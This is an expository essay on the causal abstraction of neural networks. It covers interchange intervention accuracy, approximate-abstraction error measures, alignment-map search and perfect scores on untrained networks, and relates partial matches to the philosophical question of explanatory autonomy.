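# What partial and approximate abstractions of neural networks imply for explanatory autonomy

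## High-level models, networks and the question of a partial match

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the network produces the right outputs. The network's makers do not choose how it solves the task, and they cannot easily work that out from the numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. They usually propose a high-level model, which is a small algorithm with a few named variables, as an account of what the network computes. They test the model by making matching changes to it and to the network, then checking whether the two respond alike.

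A high-level model rarely predicts a network's response to every intervention. It may predict most responses and miss the rest, and it is not obvious how the misses affect the explanation. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over the related question of whether a higher-level explanation (of a market, a mind, a gas) is good as it stands or is only a substitute for a longer explanation in terms of particles. The view that it is good as it stands is called explanatory autonomy. An imperfect match challenges that view because the details that the high-level model leaves out seem to matter, at least sometimes.

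### Networks and algorithms as causal models

To compare an algorithm with a network, we need to describe both in the same format. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses causal models for this. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Some variables are inputs, some are outputs, and the rest are intermediate. To run the model, we set the inputs, then compute the intermediate variables and finally the outputs.

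A simple case comes from Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They took GPT-2 small, an early language model, and trained it further until it could add three whole numbers between 1 and 10 without error. One algorithm it might be using has three inputs X, Y and Z, an intermediate variable P and an output O:

P = X + Y

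O = P + Z

The network is also a causal model, but a much larger one. Its variables are activations, the numbers computed at each layer during a run, and its mechanisms are the arithmetic that computes each layer from the one before. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and holds 768 numbers per layer for each token (a chunk of text). The prompt for a sum has six tokens, so there are about 4,600 numbers after each layer, compared with the algorithm's single P.

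An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If P is held at 20, the output becomes 20 + Z whatever X and Y are, since P no longer depends on them. Correct answers on ordinary runs can't distinguish an algorithm that adds X and Y first from one that adds Y and Z first, because both give the same sums. Being able to decode X + Y from the activations doesn't establish that the network uses it, either. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, an observer might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Changing the activations and observing the output shows whether the network uses the information they carry.

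### An interchange intervention by hand

Setting an internal variable to an arbitrary number may put a network in a state that no real input would produce, so researchers usually take the value from another run. In an interchange intervention, they run the system on one input, the base, while fixing an internal variable to the value it takes on a second input, the source. Millière and Buckner describe a version called activation patching, using capitals as an example. The network receives the prompt "The capital of Germany is", but one component gets the activations it had on the same prompt about France. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that the network uses to choose the answer.

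For the addition algorithm, suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The source run gives P = 4 + 5 = 9. When the base is run with P held at 9, the algorithm adds 9 to the base's own Z, which is 3, and outputs 12 without using the base's 1 and 2. Without this intervention, the base gives 6 and the source gives 15.

The experimenter then does the same to the network. They run it on "4+5+6=" and record the activations that supposedly hold P. Then they run it on "1+2+3=", overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers finish. An answer of 12 counts as a success. An answer of 6 would suggest that the overwritten activations make no difference here, and an answer of 15 would suggest that they carry the whole sum, including Z.

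One success proves little, though. Pîslar and colleagues considered seven candidate algorithms, which differ only in what P holds before the last step adds whatever is missing. All seven agree on every ordinary sum. Here is what each predicts for the base (1, 2, 3) with two different sources:

| P holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 |
| Y | 9 | 13 |
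| Z | 9 | 8 |
| X + Y | 12 | 16 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 15 |
| X + Z | 12 | 11 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 | 18 |

With the source (4, 5, 6), an answer of 12 fits three of the algorithms equally well, because each source number is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. With the source (4, 9, 5), all seven algorithms give different answers. A serious test therefore uses many pairs of base and source, and the choice of pairs matters.

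### Alignment maps and exact abstraction

Most of the difficulty lies in identifying "the activations that supposedly hold P". Somebody has to propose which part of the network corresponds to P, and which states of that part correspond to which values of P. This proposal, called the alignment map, assigns each high-level variable a group of low-level variables and a function that translates the group's state into a value. It leaves out the remaining low-level variables.

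A small hand-built network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows how such a map works. The network must decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the two verdicts. In the network, two neurons check the first pair. One holds the first input minus the second and the other holds the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by zero. Both neurons are therefore at zero when the inputs are equal, and one is positive when they are not. The alignment map assigns "same" when the two neurons have equal values and "different" when they do not.

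With inputs of 0 and 1, two low-level states in this network, (1, 0) and (0, 1), count as "different". Each is a realizer of that value. The map discards which neuron was active, but the next layer gives both neurons equal weight, so swapping one realizer for the other changes nothing later in the network.

Exact abstraction is the relation that holds when a map works like this throughout. There are two routes from an intervention on the network to a high-level result. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome into high-level terms. Or one can translate the intervention first, apply it to the high-level model and run that. The high-level model is an exact abstraction if both routes end in the same place for every permitted intervention:

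τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the low-level system (the network), H is the high-level model and i is an intervention on L. Run gives the final values of all the variables, τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω does the same for interventions. In the addition example, i pastes in recorded activations and ω(i) holds P at 9. The right-hand side gives X = 1, Y = 2, Z = 3, P = 9, O = 12, and the left-hand side must give the same values.

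A description can be exact without being complete. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of computer hardware, which operates on bits of memory, and the assembly code it carries out. The code describes the computation in less detail than the hardware does, but with full precision. Leaving out detail therefore doesn't break the equation, but getting something wrong does.

Exact abstraction fails easily, because a thousand possible sums make a million ordered pairs of base and source inputs, and a single failure among them rules it out. For practical work, the same paper defines approximate abstraction, in which effects need only agree to a stated degree. The most common score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of matched interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

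### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own group of neurons. Two neurons may jointly store two values along tilted axes, so that neither neuron's activation equals either value. Rotating the coordinates aligns each axis with one of the values. The rotation is reversible, so it describes the same state without losing information.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build this step into their definition of implementation. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network after a reversible re-description from some suitable class. Grouping and discarding happen after the re-description. They illustrate the definition with a network that learned the pairs task by training. An earlier search had failed to match the algorithm to groups of the original neurons, but researchers found a match after rotating the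 numbers in a hidden layer.

What makes a class of re-descriptions suitable is an important open question. The definition is also meant as a minimum. In their view, a true claim of implementation need not explain much, because people who ask how a system works usually also want to know what it will do on untried inputs or after more training.

### Explanatory autonomy

Suppose a program sorts a list of names and puts "Zoe" ahead of "adam". It does this because it compares letters by their character codes, and in the usual codes every capital comes before every lower-case letter. Converting the names to lower case first would change the order, but running the program on a processor with a quite different layout of transistors would not. A full account of the transistors, though true, would be enormous and add nothing to this explanation.

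Calling the explanation autonomous means claiming that it is good without the lower-level detail that realizes it. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, ties this to conditional irrelevance, which means that once the values of the high-level variables are fixed, further lower-level variation makes no difference to the outcome. The claim goes beyond saying that the lower-level explanation is too hard for us. Woodward points out that Richard Feynman, who helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave, said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. Even if superconductivity followed in principle from that theory, an explanation had to show what it depends on, and nobody had yet done so.

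Even in the clearest cases of autonomy, whether an explanation can leave out the level below depends on what it is supposed to explain. If "Zoe" comes first because a memory chip is faulty, the character codes don't explain the error. Angius and Tamburrini say that explanations of computing systems in general can often leave out the physical components, but that explanations of errors caused by hardware malfunctions must refer to the parts that failed.

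People often confuse explanatory autonomy with other claims, such as the claim that high-level facts are irreducible, meaning that lower-level facts could not account for them even in principle. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the autonomy of sciences such as psychology, held both views. But Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, develops an account of autonomy that is compatible with reduction. The sorting example doesn't depend on irreducibility either, since an engineer could trace the program's entire operation down to the circuits. Ellis and Drossel (2019) defend an even stronger claim about computers, that programs exert a downward causal influence and control whether electrons flow through particular transistors. Someone can accept that the character codes explain the order of the names without having a view on downward causation.

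Another claim is that scientists can study the higher level in isolation, as psychologists do when they make progress without a theory of quantum gravity. Robertson treats that independence as a fact about how scientists work, distinct from the autonomy of the facts they uncover, though that autonomy might explain it. The two differ sharply for neural networks. Checking whether P = X + Y describes GPT-2 small requires looking inside the network and overwriting its activations, so the high-level model cannot be established in isolation. It might still be a complete and sufficient answer to the question of how the network adds.

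Robertson also argues that autonomy comes in degrees, just as a region may govern itself in some matters and depend on the state in others. A high-level explanation is partly autonomous if only some of the underlying details matter. This differs from a partial match, where a high-level model's predictions are sometimes wrong. The two may well be connected, but showing this requires an argument.

### What a score of 70% leaves open

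Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a 70% success rate for interchange interventions means that the analysis is mostly right, or whether the high-level model could be a completely misleading account of what goes on in the network.

The addition example shows why we cannot settle this from the number alone. Imagine a network that adds Y and Z first, and a researcher who tests P = X + Y on the activations that hold Y + Z. If the researcher draws bases and sources at random from the thousand sums, the wrong algorithm passes about 7% of the tests, because the two predictions coincide whenever X and Z change by the same amount. If every pair resembles (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), it passes every test. A score of 70% therefore looks like substantial evidence that the network uses something close to X + Y if the pairs were random, but like evidence that it does not if they were all of the second kind.

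A strict reading of the definition of implementation does not help much either. As Geiger, Harding and Icard observe, a network that departs from an algorithm on a single input strictly implements a different algorithm, one that includes the exception. They nonetheless take seriously the idea that the simpler, slightly wrong algorithm explains more. It may be a better guide to new cases, and if the larger system tends to correct the odd answer, the simpler algorithm describes the behaviour that the corrections move the network towards.

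That leaves three possible verdicts on a partial match, all compatible with a score of 70%. The high-level model may explain the behaviour, in which case it describes the computation correctly where it applies, and the misses are exceptions or noise around a real regularity. It may idealize the network, describing it in a way that is strictly false but helps show what the behaviour depends on. Or it may fail, because the network does something else and the agreement is a by-product of the inputs, the alignment map or the choice of tests.

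## How the degree of match is measured

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the score behind figures such as 70%, measures how often a network and a high-level model agree. Other measures also account for how far apart the two are when they disagree. The choice of measure can decide which of two high-level models looks better.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a formula for the IIA of a single high-level variable V:

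IIA = (1/N²) × Σ 1[ H(b, s) = κ(L(b, s)) ]

N is the number of possible inputs, and the sum covers all N² ordered pairs of a base b and a source s. H(b, s) is the algorithm's output on the base when V takes the value it has on the source. L(b, s) is the network's output on the base when the activations that the alignment map assigns to V take the values they have on the source. The function κ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms, for instance by picking the answer with the highest score. Each pair adds 1 to the sum if the translated output matches the algorithm's output and 0 if it doesn't.

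The paper's smallest example is a network that should answer True only if both of its inputs are True. The algorithm has a variable for each input, V₁ and V₂, and outputs "V₁ and V₂". The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and the alignment map pairs them with V₁ and V₂. With 1 for True and 0 for False, the network computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right:

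| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

When the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False) and the first variable is swapped, the algorithm gets V₁ = True from the source, keeps V₂ = True from the base and outputs True. The network gets h₁ = 0.45 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.5 from the base. The total is 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1, so the network outputs False. The outputs differ because each neuron also responds slightly to the other input. When both inputs are True, these responses add 0.05 each and bring the total above 1. They are missing after the swap because each neuron's value comes from a run in which the other input was False.

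Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs for each variable, or 32 interventions. The network fails on three pairs for each variable, so it passes 26 of the 32 tests and has an IIA of 81.25%. That is only slightly better than the 75% a network would score by always answering False, since the algorithm predicts False in 24 of the 32 cases. The network matches the algorithm in only two of the eight cases where the algorithm predicts True. However, four of its six failures are exact ties, with a total of 1.00. If ties counted as True, the network would still give the same answers on ordinary inputs, and its IIA would be 93.75%.

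A single training step on one of the failed interventions changed the weights slightly and raised the IIA to 100%. The network's answers on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

Larger networks have too many pairs to test them all, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses how much confidence to place in these estimates. Researchers must also decide what counts as the same output, which *PLOT* (2026) leaves to be defined for each task.

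IIA depends only on outputs, so the intermediate variables may disagree even when the score is perfect, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They compared more than thirty measures on simulated systems with known high-level explanations, including a gas, a predator–prey population and an early microprocessor. They also ran six small experiments, each with a valid explanation and a subtly broken one. IIA distinguished the valid explanation from the broken one in only two of the six.

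Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six faults. It can compare any of the high-level variables, and it adds noise to the low-level variables that the alignment map leaves out. Leaving a variable out implies that it has no influence on the explained computation, and the noise tests whether that is true. Without this test, the measure missed two of the six faults. Because the researchers designed the faults to be hard to detect, the experiments show what IIA can miss but not how often such faults occur in trained networks.

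### Measuring the size of an error

If an algorithm predicts 12, IIA treats an answer of 13 and an answer of 30 as equally wrong. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) instead starts from a distance between states of the high-level model. The researcher chooses the distance, and can give some variables more weight than others or ignore some entirely. For addition, the obvious distance is the difference between the algorithm's sum and the network's.

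Their first measure takes the worst case:

max over i and u of dist( τ(Run(L, u, i)), Run(H, u′, ω(i)) )

As in the definition of exact abstraction, i is an intervention, and τ and ω translate from L to H. The context u is new and covers everything determined outside the model. For a network, we can take it to be the base input. Its high-level counterpart is u′, and where contexts can be paired in several ways, the definition uses the most favourable pairing. The formula measures the distance between the end points of the two routes for each intervention and context, then takes the largest. If that distance is at most α, then H is an α-approximate abstraction of L, and no prediction is off by more than α. When α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

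The second measure averages over contexts:

max over i of Σ Pr(u) × dist( τ(Run(L, u, i)), Run(H, u′, ω(i)) )

The sum runs over all contexts, and Pr(u) is the probability of context u. A large error on a very rare input now adds little to the total, but the measure still depends on the worst-case intervention.

Beckers and colleagues offer a third measure for people who can tolerate small errors but not serious ones. It is the probability, under the least favourable intervention, that the error is at least some threshold β.

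Their last measure deals with realizers. There are usually many low-level ways to carry out one high-level intervention, and some of them are bizarre. We could in principle set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, so that the average came out right. Nobody who talks about setting the temperature has this in mind, and a heater with a fan is much more likely to warm the room evenly. Beckers and colleagues argue that the whole point of an abstraction is often to exclude rare boundary cases of this kind, as when people apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. They therefore weight each low-level intervention i by the probability that it is how the high-level intervention j comes about:

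max over j of Σ Pr(u) × Σ Pr(i | j) × dist( τ(Run(L, u, i)), Run(H, u′, j) )

Weighting can make a rare, large error look small, as in the addition network from the previous section. Of its thousand possible sums, 80 have X + Y = 9, and each supplies a recorded state that should set P to 9. Suppose one of these states makes the network's answer wrong by 8, whatever the base, while the other 79 cause no error. For P = 9, the worst-case error is then 8, but the weighted error is 0.1 if all 80 states are equally likely.

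This matters for explanatory autonomy because conditional irrelevance requires that it make no difference which of the 80 states realizes P = 9, and here it does. This difference barely shows in the weighted measure. All 80 states come from ordinary sums, so it is harder to dismiss any of them as a boundary case than it is to dismiss the superheated corner, which never comes up in practice.

### A general scheme

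In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues bring such measures under one formula:

S over i ~ P of Sim( τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i)) )

The general measure leaves three choices open. Sim is a function that compares the two end states and returns a number for their similarity or distance. P is a probability distribution over interventions, and S is a statistic, such as the mean, that summarizes the results. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the case where Sim is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't, P is a distribution over interchange interventions, and S is the mean. If P only pairs inputs with themselves, the interventions change nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy.

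The paper illustrates the scheme with a low-level model that adds two whole numbers and a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten. The map τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the low-level model gives 42, which τ rounds down to 40, but the high-level model adds 10 and 20 and gives 30. For 12 + 25, both routes give 30. The error is 10 when the final digits add up to ten or more, which happens in 45% of cases, and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues use the mean absolute difference, which is 4.5 even though no single addition is off by that amount. The same errors give a score of 55% if exact matches are counted, and a worst-case error of 10.

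### When measures rank models differently

Suppose researchers test two high-level models, A and B, on the same 1,000 interventions on an addition network. Model A gets 300 predictions wrong, each by 1. Model B gets three wrong, but each by 27, the largest possible error when sums run from 3 to 30.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 70% | 99.7% | B |
| Mean error | 0.3 | 0.081 | B |
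| Mean squared error | 0.3 | 2.187 | A |
| Share of cases off by 1 or more | 30% | 0.3% | B |
| Share of cases off by 2 or more | 0% | 0.3% | A |
| Worst-case error | 1 | 27 | A |

Squaring the errors reverses the ranking, and so does moving the threshold from 1 to 2. Model B also shows why worst-case error is hard to measure. A researcher who tried 100 of the 1,000 interventions at random would miss all three failures, and so find no errors, about 73% of the time.

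Language models involve a further choice, because they give a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can check whether the most likely word is the same, or they can compare the probabilities. A common way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

In the KL divergence, p is the network's probability for a word and q is the probability under the proposed explanation. Suppose the network gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. One explanation predicts 49% and 51%, so the divergence is about 0.0008. Another predicts 90% and 10%, so the divergence is about 0.49. The first explanation is far better by this measure, even though only the second agrees with the network that "Mary" is more likely.

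In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals among circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour, and researchers test it by overwriting the signals from everything else. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automated methods had found for four language tasks. They ranked the two circuits in each pair by KL divergence on one set of prompts, and by how often each gave the full network's answer on another set. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the KL ranking favoured the circuit that agreed with the full network less often.

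Some of these reversals may be noise, since each set had only 100 prompts. Many may also involve circuits that are about equally good. When Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with circuits they had altered themselves, the average loss of agreement from following the KL ranking was 1 to 4 percentage points in the four language tasks. Still, in 333 of those reversals, following the KL ranking lowered agreement by at least 5 points.

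A theorem in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) helps explain when the two kinds of measure come apart. It concerns logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities:

IIA ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D/ε²

D is the mean squared distance between the logits of the network and those of the high-level model. M(2ε) is the probability that the network's top answer leads the runner-up by 2ε or less. The bound holds for any positive ε, because the two models give the same answer whenever the lead is more than 2ε and no logit differs between them by more than ε, and a logit differs by more than ε in at most a fraction D/ε² of cases. If D is 0.01, ε is 0.5 and 5% of leads are no larger than 1, then IIA is at least 91%. But if most leads are tiny, even very accurate logits don't guarantee that the answers match. The network that computes "and" has the same weakness, since most of its failures occur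 exactly at the threshold.

### How errors combine when abstractions are stacked

Researchers often simplify a network in stages, for example by reducing it to a circuit and then describing the circuit with an algorithm. If each stage is an exact abstraction of the one before, the algorithm is also an exact abstraction of the network. When the stages are only approximate, the algorithm may not be a good approximation of the network, even if each stage closely approximates the one before.

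*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that whether the errors of successive simplifications limit the total error depends on the measure. In the paper's example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes that of the other. With both machines at their highest setting, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. The divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52, far more than the sum of 0.61. The original model predicts a temperature above the lowest value in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01%. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the divergence between the original and final models can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence for each step is arbitrarily small.

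They avoid the problem with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Imagine that a fair coin decides which of two models will generate an outcome. If we see the outcome but not the coin, how much have we learned about which way it landed? The answer is 0 bits if the models make identical predictions and 1 bit if their predictions never overlap. The distance is the square root of this quantity, and the error of an abstraction is the largest distance over all high-level interventions. Rischel and Weichwald prove that such errors at most add up:

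error(L to H₂) ≤ error(L to H₁) + error(H₁ to H₂)

For the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

The Jensen–Shannon distance, however, ignores how far apart two definite answers are. If we compare each of the 1,000 additions separately, models A and B both get the maximum error of 1, because each is wrong at least once. Rischel and Weichwald see an advantage in not having to choose a distance between outcomes, because choosing one means deciding how much the newly invented high-level variables matter, and anyone who knows what a model is for can test it on that task directly. Beckers and colleagues think some such choice is inevitable, since researchers care about different aspects of a system. The choice seems worth making for sums, where 13 is closer to 12 than 30 is, but it is less clear what would make one wrong name closer to the right one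 than another.

With the distances of Beckers and colleagues, the order of the steps matters. If H is an exact abstraction of L, and we replace H with a model whose predictions differ from it by at most α, the result is an α-approximate abstraction of L. If we approximate the low-level system first and abstract afterwards, the bound becomes kα, where k is the most by which the map τ stretches a low-level difference. A map that translates two nearly equal activations into very different values has a large k, so a negligible error in the activations can become a serious one in the algorithm. (They also prove that, when each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, every approximate abstraction of a network is an exact abstraction of some altered network, a result that matters for idealization.)

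Later definitions of abstraction error differ on whether to keep using the worst-case error. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) keeps it and measures error with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Méloux and colleagues use the mean error, which is easier to estimate from a sample. Their definition still ensures that valid abstractions remain valid when stacked.

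### Matching the measure to the question

Lorenz and Tull (2026) report in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. There may never be a single best measure, because people want different things from an explanation.

A high-level model with a high IIA is a good candidate for explaining why a network usually gets its sums right, even if the model is badly wrong in a few odd cases. A model used to estimate the network's answers needs a low mean error, but it can make frequent small mistakes. The claim that the details beneath P never matter is much stronger. It requires a worst-case error of zero, which an average can establish only if it is perfect and covers every case.

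The choice of measure also depends on the circumstances in which the abstraction is expected to be used. Beckers and colleagues' second measure averages over contexts but takes the worst intervention, which suits someone who may intervene in any permitted way under familiar conditions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) proposes a measure that instead averages over interventions and takes the worst case over a range of environments, which are probability distributions over background conditions. This measure suits someone who expects those conditions to change.

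Sometimes an abstraction has a use specific enough to set the standard for judging its match. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. The sum of two error terms limits how much an action's expected reward can change when the agent switches to a simpler model. Explanations of networks seldom have such a clear use, so researchers who report a score need to say what question it is meant to answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the required degree of match may vary even within one network, because safety may require a perfect match on some inputs but not on others. A single overall score can't show whether a model meets that requirement because, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes of IIA, it doesn't show which inputs the failures occur on.

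## What the score depends on besides the network

Two teams could test the same algorithm on the same network with the same measure, and one could report a poor score while the other reports a perfect one. This might happen because one team looks for the algorithm's variables only among individual neurons, while the other allows complex transformations of the activations. Or the teams might agree on a circuit but differ in the values they use to overwrite everything outside it.

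### Searching for an alignment map

In a small hand-built network, researchers can read the alignment map off the weights. In a trained network, they usually have to search for it, and the usual method, distributed alignment search, is itself a kind of training. They pick a layer and decide how many numbers each variable of the algorithm may occupy. A reversible function then converts the layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. To intervene on a variable, the researchers replace its part of the list with the values from the source input, reverse the function and run the remaining layers. Training adjusts the function, but not the network, to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The reported IIA is measured on pairs of inputs not used in training.

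Most researchers restrict the function to rotations and similar linear maps. They assume that networks store information along straight directions in the space of activations, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of abstraction does not require this restriction, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it a perfect map always exists under five assumptions:

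- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends. This holds for text.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never give the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task on ordinary runs.

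Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions that use values from real inputs. The assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers (the design behind most language models) with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding.

The addition task shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose a network adds Y and Z first but keeps traces of all three numbers, and we want to show that it computes P = X + Y. Its activations on 1 + 2 + 3 identify all three numbers, so an unrestricted map can compute X + Y itself, write the result in the place reserved for P, and keep everything else about the input in the remaining places. Now we replace P with 9, the value of X + Y for the source input (4, 5, 6). This combines P = 9 with the remaining information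 from (1, 2, 3), which never happens on an ordinary run. We can therefore choose which activations this combination stands for, and we choose some that make the later layers output 12. We do the same for every other combination. Because the inputs can be listed, there are enough unused states to give each combination its own, which keeps the map reversible.

The map computes the sum 9 + 3 = 12. The network contributes only a state that leads to the answer 12. The same method would work for each of the seven candidate algorithms for addition.

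### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps in practice. One of their tests used indirect-object identification, in which a model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom found a key, and Tom gave it to" and has to continue with "Anna". Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. They compared it with open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and used reversible neural networks as the maps.

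Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet at every size the researchers found a map with an IIA of 100% for the untrained model, whose weights were still random. After full training, the two smallest models scored lower than they had before training. A random network cannot identify indirect objects, so the algorithm cannot be explaining how it does so, and the perfect score must come from the map.

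The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training and even before it. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Training seems to have put the variable into a form that increasingly simple maps could find. How complex a map must be to reach a given score may therefore be better evidence about the network than the score itself.

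The choice of map also affects conclusions about where a computation happens. Sutter and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear maps, the IIA for the obvious algorithm dropped sharply in the network's third layer, which suggests that the separate verdicts on the two pairs are no longer there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80% even on a randomly initialized network.

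### Control without a good explanation

Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation does not specify which re-descriptions are allowed. They accept the theorem and keep the definition. They compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who pointed out that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object runs almost any program.

They reply that even a contrived map gives control over the network. Someone who has the map can set P to 9 and get the predicted answer, and can change one variable while leaving the others alone. If an explanation only has to describe what would happen under interventions, the map is enough. But an explanation usually also has to help us predict what happens on untried inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing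 the items in each pair and then comparing the two results, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A contrived map gives us no reason to expect this, because someone has to work out its entries for arrows first.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. A map trained on sentences with one set of names worked on new sentences with those names, but its IIA was low on sentences with different names. The control that Geiger and colleagues describe is therefore guaranteed only in principle, for someone whose map covers every input. In practice, it may not extend beyond inputs similar to the map's training data.

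Geiger and colleagues also stress that such maps were hard to learn, but this was true for only one of the algorithms in the pairs task, the one that copies the first object and does the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Ordinary training was enough for the others, so we can't rely on the difficulty of finding a map to rule out bad explanations.

Allowing only linear maps would rule out the most contrived cases. This restriction also has some support, since Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But smaller networks sometimes do, and they describe recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, that learned to repeat sequences. These networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector of activations and its position in the vector's magnitude. A search limited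 to linear maps could easily give a low score to a variable that such a network does use. A low score may therefore mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the maps were too simple.

### The dispute over subspace interventions

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied interventions that replace a component's activations only along a chosen direction. They argued that such an intervention can produce the expected output through a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally.

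A layer of three numbers is enough to show the problem. For an input x, suppose the layer computes

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x. The number h₃ does all the work, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always zero. Let the base be 3 and the source 8, and intervene along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ in equal parts. The base and the source differ by 5 in h₁ and not at all in h₂, so the intervention adds 2.5 to each. The layer now holds 5.5, 2.5 and 3, and the output is 2 × 2.5 + 3 = 8.

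This matches the source's answer, as it does for every pair of inputs, so the direction has perfect IIA for x. But h₃ still holds 3, and the intervention worked by switching on h₂, which is never active on ordinary inputs.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. Sutter and colleagues summarize them as arguing that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the explanations still allow prediction and control. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this reply and the published version of the original paper, so the two groups overlapped. Jørgensen and colleagues made a similar point about definitions in 2025. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues think the disagreement goes away once each side states what the explanation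 is for.

That seems right for the three-number layer. Someone who only wants to change the output can use the mixed direction, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know how the network normally gets from x to its output. Explanatory autonomy concerns explanations of that normal process.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

Even when a map only matches groups of neurons to variables, more than one algorithm may get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their first example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first is true, checks whether only the second is, and accepts either. The researchers listed 56 such algorithms built from simple logical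 steps.

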